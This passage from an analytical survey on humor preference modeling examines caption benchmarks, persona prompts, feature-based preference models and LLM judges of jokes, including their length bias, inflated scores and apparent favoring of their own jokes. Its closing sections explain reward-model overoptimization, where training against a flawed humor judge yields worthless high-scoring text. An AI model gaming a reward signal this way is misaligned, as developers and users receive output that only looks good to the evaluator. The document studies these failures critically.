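Adding more options also lowers scores. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tests, includes a caption task with ten choices. One caption ranked in the crowd's top ten, and the others ranked around 1,000th. In the sample question, two people are drinking wine in a restaurant, and one is wearing a suit of armor. The right answer is "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged." Another option is "Sorry. It's laundry day." A reader who prefers the laundry joke gets the question wrong, even though their only possible mistake is about what other people like.

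GPT-4o had the best score among the models tested, 23 percent, where guessing would give 10. That looks dreadful beside the 70 percent or so that Kazemi and colleagues report for a similar model, GPT-4 Turbo, on pairs. But the two results are about equally good. A model that prefers the popular caption to a given rival 70 percent of the time gives it odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1, against that rival. If the Bradley-Terry model extends to ten options in the usual way, with the choice of each option proportional to its strength, the chance of picking the popular caption over nine such rivals is

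2.33 / (2.33 + 9) ≈ 21 percent

The same calculation for an accuracy of 84.7 percent gives about 38 percent. A developer might think the model was nearly useless at humor or fairly good at it, depending on whether they saw only the ten-way score or only the pairwise score.

Some of the difficulty also came from the benchmark's cartoon descriptions rather than from humor. The descriptions were machine-written and came from Zhang and colleagues' collection, in which Zhou and colleagues found many mistakes. If a description leaves out the detail that a caption depends on, even a perfect judge of humor may pick the wrong caption.

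Training models to reason at length helped little on this task. OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored far above GPT-4o on most of the benchmark's formal problems, got 16 percent of the caption questions right. With 200 questions, the difference between 16 and 23 percent could be chance, but an advantage as large as o3-mini's in arithmetic would have been obvious. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

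### Describing an audience and showing its choices

Describing an audience to a model would take much less work than collecting thousands of the audience's choices. Zhou and colleagues tried this with eleven persona prompts. In some, they asked the model to judge as The New Yorker's readers or editors would. In others, they asked it to imagine being a particular kind of person, such as a lawyer in their fifties who grew up in New York City, or being Bob Mankoff.

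The persona prompts barely helped. GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent both with no persona and with the Mankoff persona. Its best persona, a female lawyer, reached 76.5 percent, but most of these figures come from 200 pairs and have a margin of error of about six points. The model o3-mini scored 70 percent with no persona and did worse with each of the eleven personas. A Gemini model improved with most of them, but it started at 47 percent, below chance, and never got above 61.5 percent.

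Zhou and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that models poorly understand what particular groups and individuals like, though the conclusion may be right. As evidence, they note that answers given as a computer science student matched those of the other personas 88 percent of the time. But the answer key was always the whole crowd's ranking, and nobody had collected lawyers' votes separately. A model could imitate female lawyers perfectly and still score no better if the crowd has different tastes. The 88 percent match also isn't necessarily too high. Meaney and colleagues found only small average differences between men's and women's ratings of jokes, so real groups might agree on most pairs ranked as far apart as these.

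Longer descriptions may work somewhat better. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash either a short list of demographic facts or a life story several paragraphs long. The model made 20 choices for each of 49 caption contests. With the life stories, its majority choice matched the crowd's in 59.2 percent of contests, compared with 51.0 percent for the short descriptions, a difference of only four contests. The share of the 20 choices that went to the crowd's favorite, a more sensitive measure, rose from 52.0 to 59.8 percent (the 95 percent interval for the gain was 3.2 to 12.8 points). The life stories probably helped, but the model still scored far below what fine-tuning achieved on Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs.

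Examples of an audience's past choices seem to be more useful than a description of the audience. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026) tests this with language models as both players and judges in a party game where players submit cards and a judge picks the funniest. The researchers kept only hands on which two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, had stable but opposite preferences, so a player that followed its own taste would almost always lose. Telling the player which model was judging helped only a little. Showing it the judge's past choices helped a lot, and adding the judge's reasons helped further.

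The benefit is probably larger than it would be in ordinary play because the researchers selected hands with opposite preferences. A language model's taste may also be more consistent than a person's, and so easier to learn from a few examples. Still, the result fits the caption experiments, where five of the crowd's choices in Zhou and colleagues' prompts weren't enough, but thousands were. A crowd with mixed tastes may need more examples than one judge with steady preferences.

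### Seventeen features and a regression

A fine-tuned language model shows little of what it has learned about an audience. For their MWAHAHA entry, Tikhonov and Ivanov built a preference model whose reasons people could read.

For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 generate associations, expand and refine them, and combine them into the system's 50 candidate jokes. To get more variety, the researchers also use a prompting method that draws out less likely answers. Code then removes jokes that break the contest's rules, such as those that omit a required word, and only one joke is kept from each group of near-identical ones.

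To choose among the rest, Tikhonov and Ivanov needed a list of qualities that might matter to an audience. They showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had already compared and asked for seven to ten short descriptions of how the jokes in each pair differed, which produced several thousand descriptions. Software grouped those with similar meanings, the researchers dropped the small groups, and a language model merged groups that overlapped. Seventeen features remained, including "Clear Punchline", "Economy of Words", "Avoid Cliche", "Self-Deprecation" and "Dark Humor".

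A language model then compares two jokes on each feature, giving a 1 if joke A fits the feature better, a 0 if joke B does, and 0.5 if they are equal. In one of the paper's examples, somebody in joke A knows all the digits of pi but forgets the order, and somebody in joke B is afraid of pi and won't listen when told the fear is irrational. The model gave "Natural Dialogue" a 1 because joke A is a conversation, and "Wordplay with Purpose" a 0 because joke B has the pun.

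The last step is a regression, which learns from people's choices how much each feature matters. In its simplest form, the prediction is

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

where each x is a feature value, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. If ŷ is above 0.5, the model predicts that people will prefer joke A. The researchers first fit the weights with a penalty on their absolute sizes (a method called LASSO), which sets the least useful weights to exactly zero. They then refit the remaining ones with a penalty on their squares, which keeps any single weight from growing too large. To rank the candidates for a prompt, the system predicts the winner of many pairs and combines the results with the Bradley-Terry model.

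A reader can inspect the weights and see, for example, whether an audience likes dark humor. But the feature values come from a language model, which makes mistakes. In one example from the paper, the language model gave the maximum score for "Character-Driven Humor" to a joke that has no characters: air for your tires now costs a dollar because of inflation. The regression can give little weight to a feature that is often wrong, but it can't recover information about a joke that the feature values don't capture.

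### Comparing jokes side by side

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested the method on human preferences from three sources: Reddit votes, assessors hired through Scale AI, and Humor Arena, their own website for comparing machine-written jokes. They also tested two simpler methods. In the pointwise method, the language model gives each joke its 17 feature values without seeing the other joke, and the regression predicts that the joke with the higher total score will win. In the direct method, a language model answers which joke is better. The table shows how often each method matched the human choice.

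| | Features compared side by side | Features scored one joke at a time | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 63% | 41% |
| Scale AI | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 45% | 37% |

Side-by-side comparison did best on all three. The researchers take this as evidence that relative judgments give a stronger signal than absolute scores. But a language model produced the absolute scores, so the result concerns how best to describe jokes to a preference model. It doesn't show that human raters should choose between jokes instead of scoring them. The size of the advantage on Humor Arena is also hard to interpret, because a baseline that scores 45 percent has learned nothing useful about that audience.

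The direct method's scores are stranger, since random guessing would be right about half the time. The direct method was right on 32 percent of the Scale AI pairs. If the language model always named one joke, then choosing the joke it rejected would be right on 68 percent. That would beat the full method's 64 percent without any features or training. A language model's tastes could reliably oppose those of three different audiences, but this seems unlikely.

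How the researchers counted ties is a more likely explanation. If the language model could answer that the jokes were equally good, and those answers counted as errors, the chance level would no longer be 50 percent. If it had called 40 percent of pairs ties, its accuracy on the rest would be 68 percent for Reddit, 53 percent for Scale AI and 62 percent for Humor Arena. Asking about each pair twice, with the jokes in both orders, and counting inconsistent answers as errors could have a similar effect. The paper doesn't report whether ties were possible or how ties were scored. Without that information, the table can't show that language models are worse than chance at judging jokes, or how much the 17 features improve on asking directly.

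### Moving to another audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov also trained the side-by-side model on each audience and tested it on the others. Again, guessing would give 50 percent.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes had the best score on its own audience, 83 percent, but scored only 51 or 52 percent on the other two, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A small part of that drop comes from differences in difficulty between the test sets. The model trained on Scale AI's assessors scored higher on Reddit's pairs than on its own audience's pairs, which suggests that Reddit's pairs are easier to predict.

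Comparing models on the same test set is fairer. On Humor Arena's pairs, the Humor Arena model got 77 percent, the Scale AI model 66 and the Reddit model 51. On Scale AI's pairs, the Scale AI model got 64 percent and the Humor Arena model 61. Some of what a model learns from one audience therefore helps it predict another's taste, but how much varies widely, and high accuracy on the original audience doesn't predict it.

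Tikhonov and Ivanov report that features such as "Clear Punchline" and "Subverting Expectations" mattered in all three datasets, while others mattered only in some. This roughly fits the idea that audiences share some standards of craft but differ in their favorite subjects and styles. The pointwise models learned little about their own audiences and carried over almost nothing to unfamiliar ones, where they averaged about 51 percent.

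The three datasets differ in more than their audiences. Reddit users voted on jokes posted to the site, Scale AI's assessors judged a mixture of human and machine jokes, and Humor Arena's visitors compared only machine-written one-liners. A model trained on Reddit votes could fail on Humor Arena because the two audiences have different tastes, because machine jokes differ from Reddit jokes, or because votes measure something different from direct choices. To isolate taste, researchers would need to show the same pairs of jokes to two audiences in the same way, train a model on one audience's choices, and test it on the other's.

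*One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) provides separate evidence that the kind of joke matters. It describes models trained on one humor dataset and tested on others, including dad jokes, one-liners and headlines. Mistral reached 67 to 75 percent accuracy on several datasets it hadn't trained on, especially after training on dad jokes or jokes from Amazon. Llama 2 transferred less well from the same data, so the result also depends on the model.

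In MWAHAHA, Tikhonov and Ivanov had to rely on this kind of transfer. They had hoped to use the trial round to adapt their model to the contest's voters, but the procedures didn't allow it, so they used Humor Arena's preferences instead. They also applied the same 17 features to jokes in Spanish and Chinese. No entry picked at random from the same 50 candidates, so the contest doesn't show whether the preference model chose better jokes than chance would have.

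The transfer results matter for anyone who uses a reward model on people other than its raters, because the model's scores don't indicate that the audience has changed. A developer who trained a model on Reddit votes and measured 83 percent accuracy on further Reddit votes would be choosing almost at random if they used it to pick jokes for Humor Arena's visitors.

A fairly small test can check this. If 200 people from the new audience each judge one pair, the accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about seven points, which is small enough to tell 83 percent from 51. The pairs should come from the jokes that the model will actually have to choose between, because a test that pairs very good jokes with very bad ones would overstate its accuracy. If accuracy is low, the caption experiments suggest retraining the model on several thousand of the new audience's choices, since a written description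 of that audience is unlikely to be enough.

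## Language models as judges of humor

Collecting thousands of choices from each new audience is expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. Most have it score jokes or choose between them, but a few tell one model to answer as several different people, then add up the votes.

### A panel of voters from one model

In *Crowd Score*, Góes, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built such a panel from GPT-3. They used 52 jokes that GPT-3, two versions of Witscript and a professional comedian had written about 13 headlines. People had already rated each joke from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted a joke as funny if its average rating was at least 2, which was true of 37 jokes.

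Before adding the simulated voters, they tested how to word the question. GPT-3 had a balanced accuracy of 60 percent with the options "Funny" and "Not Funny", and 70 percent with "Funny" and "Boring". Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on funny and unfunny jokes, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Adding one funny and one unfunny example to the prompt raised the figures to 76 and 78 percent. The paper's best F1 score was 0.83, but a program that always answered "Funny" would have matched it because most of the jokes counted as funny.

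GPT-3 played all four voters on the panel, each prompted to enjoy a different kind of humor: friendly, self-enhancing, aggressive or self-defeating. The aggressive and self-defeating voters found more of the jokes funny, as they should have, since all 52 jokes were of those two kinds. But this difference appeared only when the prompt contained no examples, because adding them made the votes more accurate but nearly identical across voters.

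GPT-3 also checked its own explanation for each vote and rejected 14 percent of the votes. A human expert thought about 40 percent of the rejected votes should have counted.

Averaging helps a human panel because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Four voters simulated by one model probably share many mistakes, and adding more voters won't remove those.

Simulated voters may be more useful for imitating a known group. Zhou and colleagues got little from persona prompts, but they had no separate votes from the groups they described. 村上, 上垣外 and colleagues grouped real Oogiri voters by voting history in *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析* (a study of how these voters' tastes differ). They found that a language model's preferences can be close to one group's, and that a persona prompt can move those preferences towards a chosen group. The voting histories let them check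 whether the persona had worked.

### Scores that barely change

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, ranked nine language models by their jokes and described the judging methods they rejected. In three of them, a language model gave absolute scores to roughly 11 to 15 jokes for each of at least 1,000 headlines.

| Scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100, with a description of each band | Scores for the same headline spread over about 21 points on average |
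| Four qualities from 1 to 5, combined into a total out of 100 | 88.5% of totals were exactly 70, and all the jokes tied on 30.8% of headlines |
| 1 to 20 | 82.7% of scores fell between 13 and 16 |

Ajayi and Mitra call this "score anchoring": the judge gives the same few scores whatever the joke. Splitting funniness into four qualities didn't help, because the judge gave most jokes nearly the same four scores. Some of the jokes may have been about equally funny, but a judge that gives nearly all of them a 70 can't show which ones were better.

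Ajayi and Mitra also report that judges favored long jokes. For a headline about body wipes, Llama 3.3 70B gave its top score of 87 to jokes of 161 and 163 words, and gave 62 to two jokes, of 90 and 113 words, that they thought had tighter punchlines. This is weak evidence of a length bias, because a 44-word joke also got 87 and the correlation between length and score across all 15 jokes is only about 0.15.

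A bias towards longer jokes would be a problem in a language model judge, because people seem to slightly prefer shorter ones. Murakami and colleagues found that the most popular Oogiri answers averaged 14.1 characters and the least popular 16.4. The bias could be tested directly by padding a joke with words that add nothing and seeing whether the joke's score rises.

### High marks for answers to the wrong question

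Sakabe and colleagues checked Oogiri votes against people's scores and also tested whether language models would score the answers as people did. For each prompt, they supplemented the human answers with humorous answers from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a deliberately serious answer, and a popular answer to a different prompt. Four people and the same three models scored every answer from 0 to 4 on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy (how relatable it was) and overall funniness. The table gives average funniness scores for some of the answers.

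| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Taken from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The judges distinguished serious answers from jokes, but they barely separated popular answers from unpopular ones. Across all the answers, their funniness scores correlated with people's at 0.17 to 0.27. Noise in the human scores can't explain correlations this low. Even if each person's rating were as unreliable as those in HaHackathon, averaging four ratings would allow a correlation of about 0.60.

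People gave the unrelated answers the lowest funniness scores, while Gemini rated them almost as highly as the best human answers. Differences in taste don't explain this well, because the models also misjudged relevance, which is much closer to a question of fact than funniness is. People gave these answers an average relevance score of 0.94. Sakabe and colleagues report averages of 2.62 from GPT-4.1, 3.20 from Gemini and 2.46 from Claude.

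Sakabe and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative makes them less likely to give low marks. The judges may also have invented a connection between the prompt and the answer, or scored the answer with little regard to the prompt. The unrelated answers had won the most votes for other prompts, so many were probably funny with their original prompts.

All three model judges rated machine-written answers about as highly as the best human ones, or higher, while people rated them below the middling human ones. Among the three models' answers, every judge rated Gemini's highest on average, and people also liked Gemini's best. The results are clearer evidence of a general preference for machine-written answers than of self-preference, the term Sakabe and colleagues use.

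Sakabe and colleagues conclude that people put empathy first when judging humor and models put novelty first, because funniness correlated most strongly with empathy in people's scores and with novelty in the models' scores. One prompt was to tear up a coupon and say one line. A popular human answer, that a funeral director shouldn't say things like "See you next time!", scored 3.00 for empathy and 2.00 for funniness. GPT-4.1's answer, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", scored 1.25 for empathy and 0.75 for funniness.

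That account fits the unrelated answers, which people found fairly novel but hardly relatable. However, each person gave all the scores for an answer together, so finding an answer funny may have led them to rate it more relatable. Changing only how relatable a joke is would better test what people reward.

Newer models may judge Oogiri better. Murakami and colleagues, using a different dataset, report that GPT-5 comes close to human performance. Telling models what distinguishes popular answers also helped, particularly when they were also instructed to use this advice only when unsure.

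### Ties and self-preference in pairwise choice

A judge comparing two jokes can't give both a 70, but it can still call them equal. With Ajayi and Mitra's first pairwise prompt, which encouraged long reasoning, the judge declared a tie about 62 percent of the time. If Tikhonov and Ivanov counted ties as errors, ties this frequent could explain why the model did worse than guessing when they asked it directly which joke was better.

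Ajayi and Mitra reduced the number of ties by telling the judge to trust its first impression and to declare a tie only when the jokes were truly equal. The judge then picks a winner more often, but some of its picks may be no better than guesses.

Ajayi and Mitra also rejected four judges, partly because the judges seemed to favor their own jokes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged the nine models on five headlines, which gave each judge 40 comparisons involving its own jokes. The other two judged them on ten headlines. The table compares how often each rejected judge picked its own jokes with how often the two judges they kept picked that model's jokes on 300 headlines.

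| Model | Wins from itself | Wins from Llama 3.3 70B | Wins from Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-5's result is little evidence of self-preference, because the other judges rated its jokes nearly as highly. Gemini's result is more suspicious, because a gap of 25 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 comparisons. But without human votes on the same jokes, we can't tell whether Gemini overrated its own jokes or the other judges underrated them.

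Ajayi and Mitra found no clear self-preference in the judges they kept, noting that Llama ranked its own jokes eighth of nine. But a judge can favor its own jokes and still rank them low. Ajayi and Mitra tested nine models, including one from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, on two sets of prompts. For each of these three models, on both sets, the judge from the same family gave a higher win rate than the other judge did, by about one to four points. The difference is small and could have other causes, but it is consistent with self-preference.

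### Nine models, two judges

Ajayi and Mitra based their final prompt on the General Theory of Verbal Humor, a linguistic theory that describes a joke by six features: the clash between two ideas, the logic that connects them, the situation, the target, the narrative form and the wording. The first two are the most important. The judge must compare two jokes, choose one or declare a tie, and give a short reason. It must also label what worked in the winner, such as incongruity, wordplay or conciseness, and what failed in the loser, such as a cliché or an overexplained punchline.

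The theory-based labels make decisions easier to inspect, but they don't show that the theory improved the judging. Ajayi and Mitra changed the labels, the instructions about ties and the choice of judge at various stages. To find out what the theory contributed, they would have to give the same judge the same jokes with and without the labels, and compare both sets of choices with people's.

The main test used the 300 English prompts from MWAHAHA. Each judge compared all 36 pairs of models on every prompt, making 10,800 comparisons.

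| Model | Rating from Llama | Rating from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1308 | 1263 |
| Kimi K2 | 1157 | 1126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115 | 1059 |
| HumorGen-7B | 1093 | 1101 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1038 | 1062 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1015 | 1036 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 977 | 1009 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 761 | 746 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 537 | 598 |

HumorGen-7B is Ajayi and Mitra's own small model, which they trained to write jokes. The two judges disagree about the order of only two pairs, Gemini with HumorGen and Gemini with Claude. Kendall's tau measures this kind of agreement by subtracting the pairs in different orders from the pairs in the same order and dividing by the total:

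τ = (34 − 2) / 36 ≈ 0.889

A tau of 1 means an identical order. The figure is impressive, but it measures agreement on the ranking of models, not of individual jokes. Each model's rating comes from 2,400 comparisons, so random errors on individual jokes mostly cancel, but a bias that both judges share does not cancel. Judges also agree more easily on the order when the models differ greatly in strength. The ratings from Llama span about 770 points, whereas human voters put MWAHAHA's nine leading English systems within 47 points of one another, though these were different systems.

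Ajayi and Mitra also looked for agreement when choosing judges, and noted that the four they rejected produced no stable common ranking. Because they selected partly for agreement, they should have expected the remaining two judges to agree fairly well.

### Ninety close pairs

To compare the judges with people, Ajayi and Mitra asked three master's students to choose between jokes in 90 pairs, leaving out obviously bad ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 normally means no better than chance, was 0.505 between the two judges and 0.416 among the three students. It ranged from 0.434 to 0.458 between Llama and each student, about as high as between pairs of students (0.334 to 0.446).

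With only 90 pairs, the difference between 0.505 and 0.416 could easily be due to chance. A larger problem is that Ajayi and Mitra labeled each vote with the name of the winning model, which can make alpha high even when raters are guessing.

Suppose the nine models win equally often, and two raters toss a coin for every pair. They disagree on half the pairs, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. But two labels drawn at random from the whole set name different models eight times out of nine, so the expected disagreement is about 0.89. Alpha is then

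α = 1 − 0.5 / 0.89 ≈ 0.44

although neither rater has read a joke. If the labels were "first joke" and "second joke", the expected disagreement would be 0.5 and alpha would be 0. The students' 0.416 may therefore reflect little or no real agreement. The percentage of pairs on which they agreed would help settle this, but the paper reports only the alphas.

Their earlier study, *HumorGen*, gives more reason for doubt. Its three human raters were unanimous on 31.7 percent of 60 pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Agreement, measured by alpha, was nevertheless 0.412 when the LLM judge was included. The judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

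If the students were close to guessing, a judge that also guessed would agree with them about as well as they agreed with one another. We would then learn almost nothing about the judge from the result.

### Two reasons for judges to agree

If people agree with each other more often than chance, and two model judges agree with each other even more often, both judges could be good at finding the joke that most people prefer. Two judges that always picked the majority's favorite would always agree with each other, but they would agree less often with individual people, who have unusual tastes and lapses of attention.

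The judges could also share an error. Ajayi and Mitra's prompt, for example, lists conciseness among a winner's possible strengths and overexplaining among a loser's possible faults. Two judges reading that prompt might both favor short jokes. Suppose each picks the shorter joke 90 percent of the time, independently of the other and of how funny the jokes are. They agree when both pick the shorter joke or both pick the longer one:

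0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

Now suppose instead that each judge picks the majority's favorite 90 percent of the time. The two judges again agree on 82 percent of pairs. If each person picks the majority's favorite 75 percent of the time, and people prefer the shorter joke in half the pairs, the two cases look like this:

| Who agrees | Judges favor short jokes | Judges favor the majority's choice |
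|---|---|---|
| The two judges | 82% | 82% |
| A judge and a person | 50% | 70% |
| Two people | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Across both sets of prompts, Ajayi and Mitra's judges agreed on 82.9 percent of 25,200 comparisons, which is consistent with either case. We can distinguish the two cases only by using the comparison with people. In the first case, both judges would also rate any model that writes short jokes highly, so their rankings could match almost perfectly without reflecting what people find funny.

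### When a popularity count beats the judges

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that seem to share a taste in humor that differs from people's. The study used an online version of Cards Against Humanity in which a player sees a prompt and chooses the funniest of ten cards to complete it. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task for 4,947 rounds, each presented with the cards in two different orders.

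The models matched the player's choice 13 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Pairs of models matched each other 21 to 45 percent of the time. Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. The models could still have been good at finding the most popular card.

A simple comparison makes it unlikely that the models can reliably identify the crowd's favorite. Fettach and colleagues counted how often each card had won in other rounds, then always picked the card with the best record without looking at the prompt. This matched players' choices 19.1 percent of the time, more often than any model did. The popularity count had the advantage of data from more than 84,000 rounds, but a reliable judge should still have beaten a method that ignores the prompt.

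The models' choices were alike partly in their subject matter. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions in 31 to 40 percent of rounds, compared with 21 percent for people. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did.

The models also favored certain positions in the list, with Grok 4 tending to pick the last card and DeepSeek-V3.2 the third. Fettach and colleagues suggest that position and subject together explain much of the agreement between models, but position is an unlikely cause because they compared models that had seen the cards in different orders. Two models that both preferred the third card would usually have picked different cards. Position preferences do make each model less consistent. When the order changed, the models repeated their own choice in only 50 to 63 percent of rounds.

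### How to validate a humor judge

A validation study should use raters from the intended audience who had no part in choosing the judge or its prompt. Several people should rate each pair, so that researchers can compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. Reporting plain percentages as well as alpha would avoid the problem with Ajayi and Mitra's labels. The study would need roughly 600 pairs to reliably distinguish 70 percent agreement from 62.5 percent.

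As with a trained preference model, most of the test pairs should be as closely matched as the pairs the judge will face in use. The study should also include deliberately bad items, which Ajayi and Mitra left out of their 90 pairs. These can be answers to other prompts, jokes with the punchline removed, or good jokes padded with useless sentences. Researchers can also show the same pair in both orders to see whether the judge's choice changes. These tests need few human raters because the right result is usually obvious. Passing them wouldn't show that a judge's choices match an audience's taste, but failing them is a good reason not to use it. Sakabe and colleagues found a fault in all three of their judges by including unrelated answers. They could have missed it if they had only compared the judges with one another.

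## Training a model against an automated humor score

A judge that agrees with people only slightly more often than chance can still be useful for choosing among many jokes. A developer can use its scores for best-of-n selection or preference optimization. How well either works depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### What picking the best of 50 can gain

Suppose a model writes 50 jokes for a headline and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score. Let J be a joke's score and Q its true quality, such as the intended audience's average enjoyment, both in standard deviations from the average joke in the pool. If J and Q are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship), then

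Q = rJ + E

where r is the correlation between them and E is the part of the joke's quality that the judge misses. E averages zero whatever the score, so the chosen joke's expected quality is r times its expected score. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The developer can therefore expect a gain of about 2.25r.

A judge's accuracy on pairs gives a rough idea of r. Under the same assumptions, the judge gives the better of two randomly chosen jokes the higher score with probability

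1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The table uses this formula to convert accuracy into expected gains, in standard deviations of quality.

| Accuracy on random pairs | r | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 63% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 84.7% | 0.89 | 1.36 | 1.99 | 2.87 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.24 |

Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned caption model scored 63 percent on closely matched pairs. A judge with that accuracy would gain 0.89 standard deviations by choosing from 50 candidates, and its choice would actually be better than a randomly picked joke about 74 percent of the time. That gain is worthwhile, but a perfect judge would gain nearly as much (0.85) from only three candidates. Giving the imperfect judge 20 times as many jokes, 1,000 instead of 50, would add only another 0.4 standard deviations.

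These figures are rough because noise in the human labels lowers the measured r and easy test pairs raise it. The gain also depends on how much the candidates vary in funniness. If all 50 jokes are about equally funny, a gain of 0.89 standard deviations may be too small to notice.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. But real judges can have flaws that greatly inflate a few jokes' scores. For example, one joke in 100 might contain something, perhaps a certain phrase, that makes the judge give it top marks regardless of quality, while on all other jokes the judge is as good as the one with 63 percent accuracy.

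| Candidates | Chance that at least one triggers the flaw | Expected gain without the flaw | Expected gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.29 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, the developer almost always selects a joke that triggered the flaw, and on average that joke is no better than one picked at random. If the flaw favors bad jokes, the selected joke is worse than a random pick. The flaw would barely affect an ordinary accuracy test, because only about 2 percent of random pairs would include a joke that triggers it, lowering accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

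Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. With such errors, a very high score can be more likely to come from a large error than from a very good joke. Testing the judge on typical jokes doesn't reveal this, because selection depends on the jokes with the highest scores.

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it changes which jokes the model writes. If a model produces some worthless but high-scoring text once in 100,000 attempts, about one best-of-50 pool in 2,000 will contain it. A training run may also sample the text only once, but training then makes it more probable, so the model produces it again sooner and training reinforces it again. Eventually the model may write little else. The judge's training data may contain nothing like this text, so its accuracy on ordinary jokes can't be used to predict how it will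 score the text.

Developers usually try to limit this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original, taken over the trained model's outputs. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.9 for 50 candidates.

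Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect of this kind of pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the large model's score R with two formulas:

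Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly errors offset that benefit. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone by twice that distance. Humor researchers can't easily draw such a curve, because they would need people to rate new jokes throughout training. The score also might not improve before it gets worse.

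### A high score for "sorry"

In the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) tried several standard ways of training a small language model to write New Yorker captions. The starting model was Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 70,000 of the best-rated captions. A Bradley-Terry judge, trained on pairs of captions for the same cartoon, then scored the model's own captions.

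The judge chose the caption that people preferred in 64.65 percent of test pairs, but Lange had left out pairs with very similar ratings. Within each cartoon, Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the crowd's was only 0.129, so the judge agreed with the crowd on about 56 percent of pairs. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed, their correlation would be about 0.2, and the crowd would rate the judge's top choice from 50 captions about 0.45 standard deviations above average.

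The judge's scores also depended on some features unrelated to humor. Some captions in the data end with an @ sign and the writer's name. When Lange removed this text from 642 captions, 70.5 percent of them got a higher score, and the average rise was about 0.7 standard deviations of the judge's scores. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", but the judge gave a much higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a conventional sentence that would fit many cartoons about skin complaints.

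The second part of the reward was an attempt to put incongruity-resolution theory into a formula. If x is the cartoon's description and y is the caption, the reward is proportional to

log p(x given y) − log p(y given x)

A language model supplies both probabilities. The first term is high if the cartoon is easy to predict from the caption, so it rewards relevance. The second is low if the caption is hard to predict from the cartoon, so subtracting it rewards surprise. A good joke should do well on both. But a badly written caption is also hard to predict, and it can mention enough of the cartoon to count as relevant.

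Lange trained five versions of the model with GRPO, using different mixtures of the two rewards, and a sixth with DPO. At the lower of two randomness settings, the judge gave all six average scores of 0.847 or 0.848, compared with 0.847 for the fine-tuned model they started from. Training had hardly changed the captions. Even the two models that differed most wrote identical captions 68 percent of the time.

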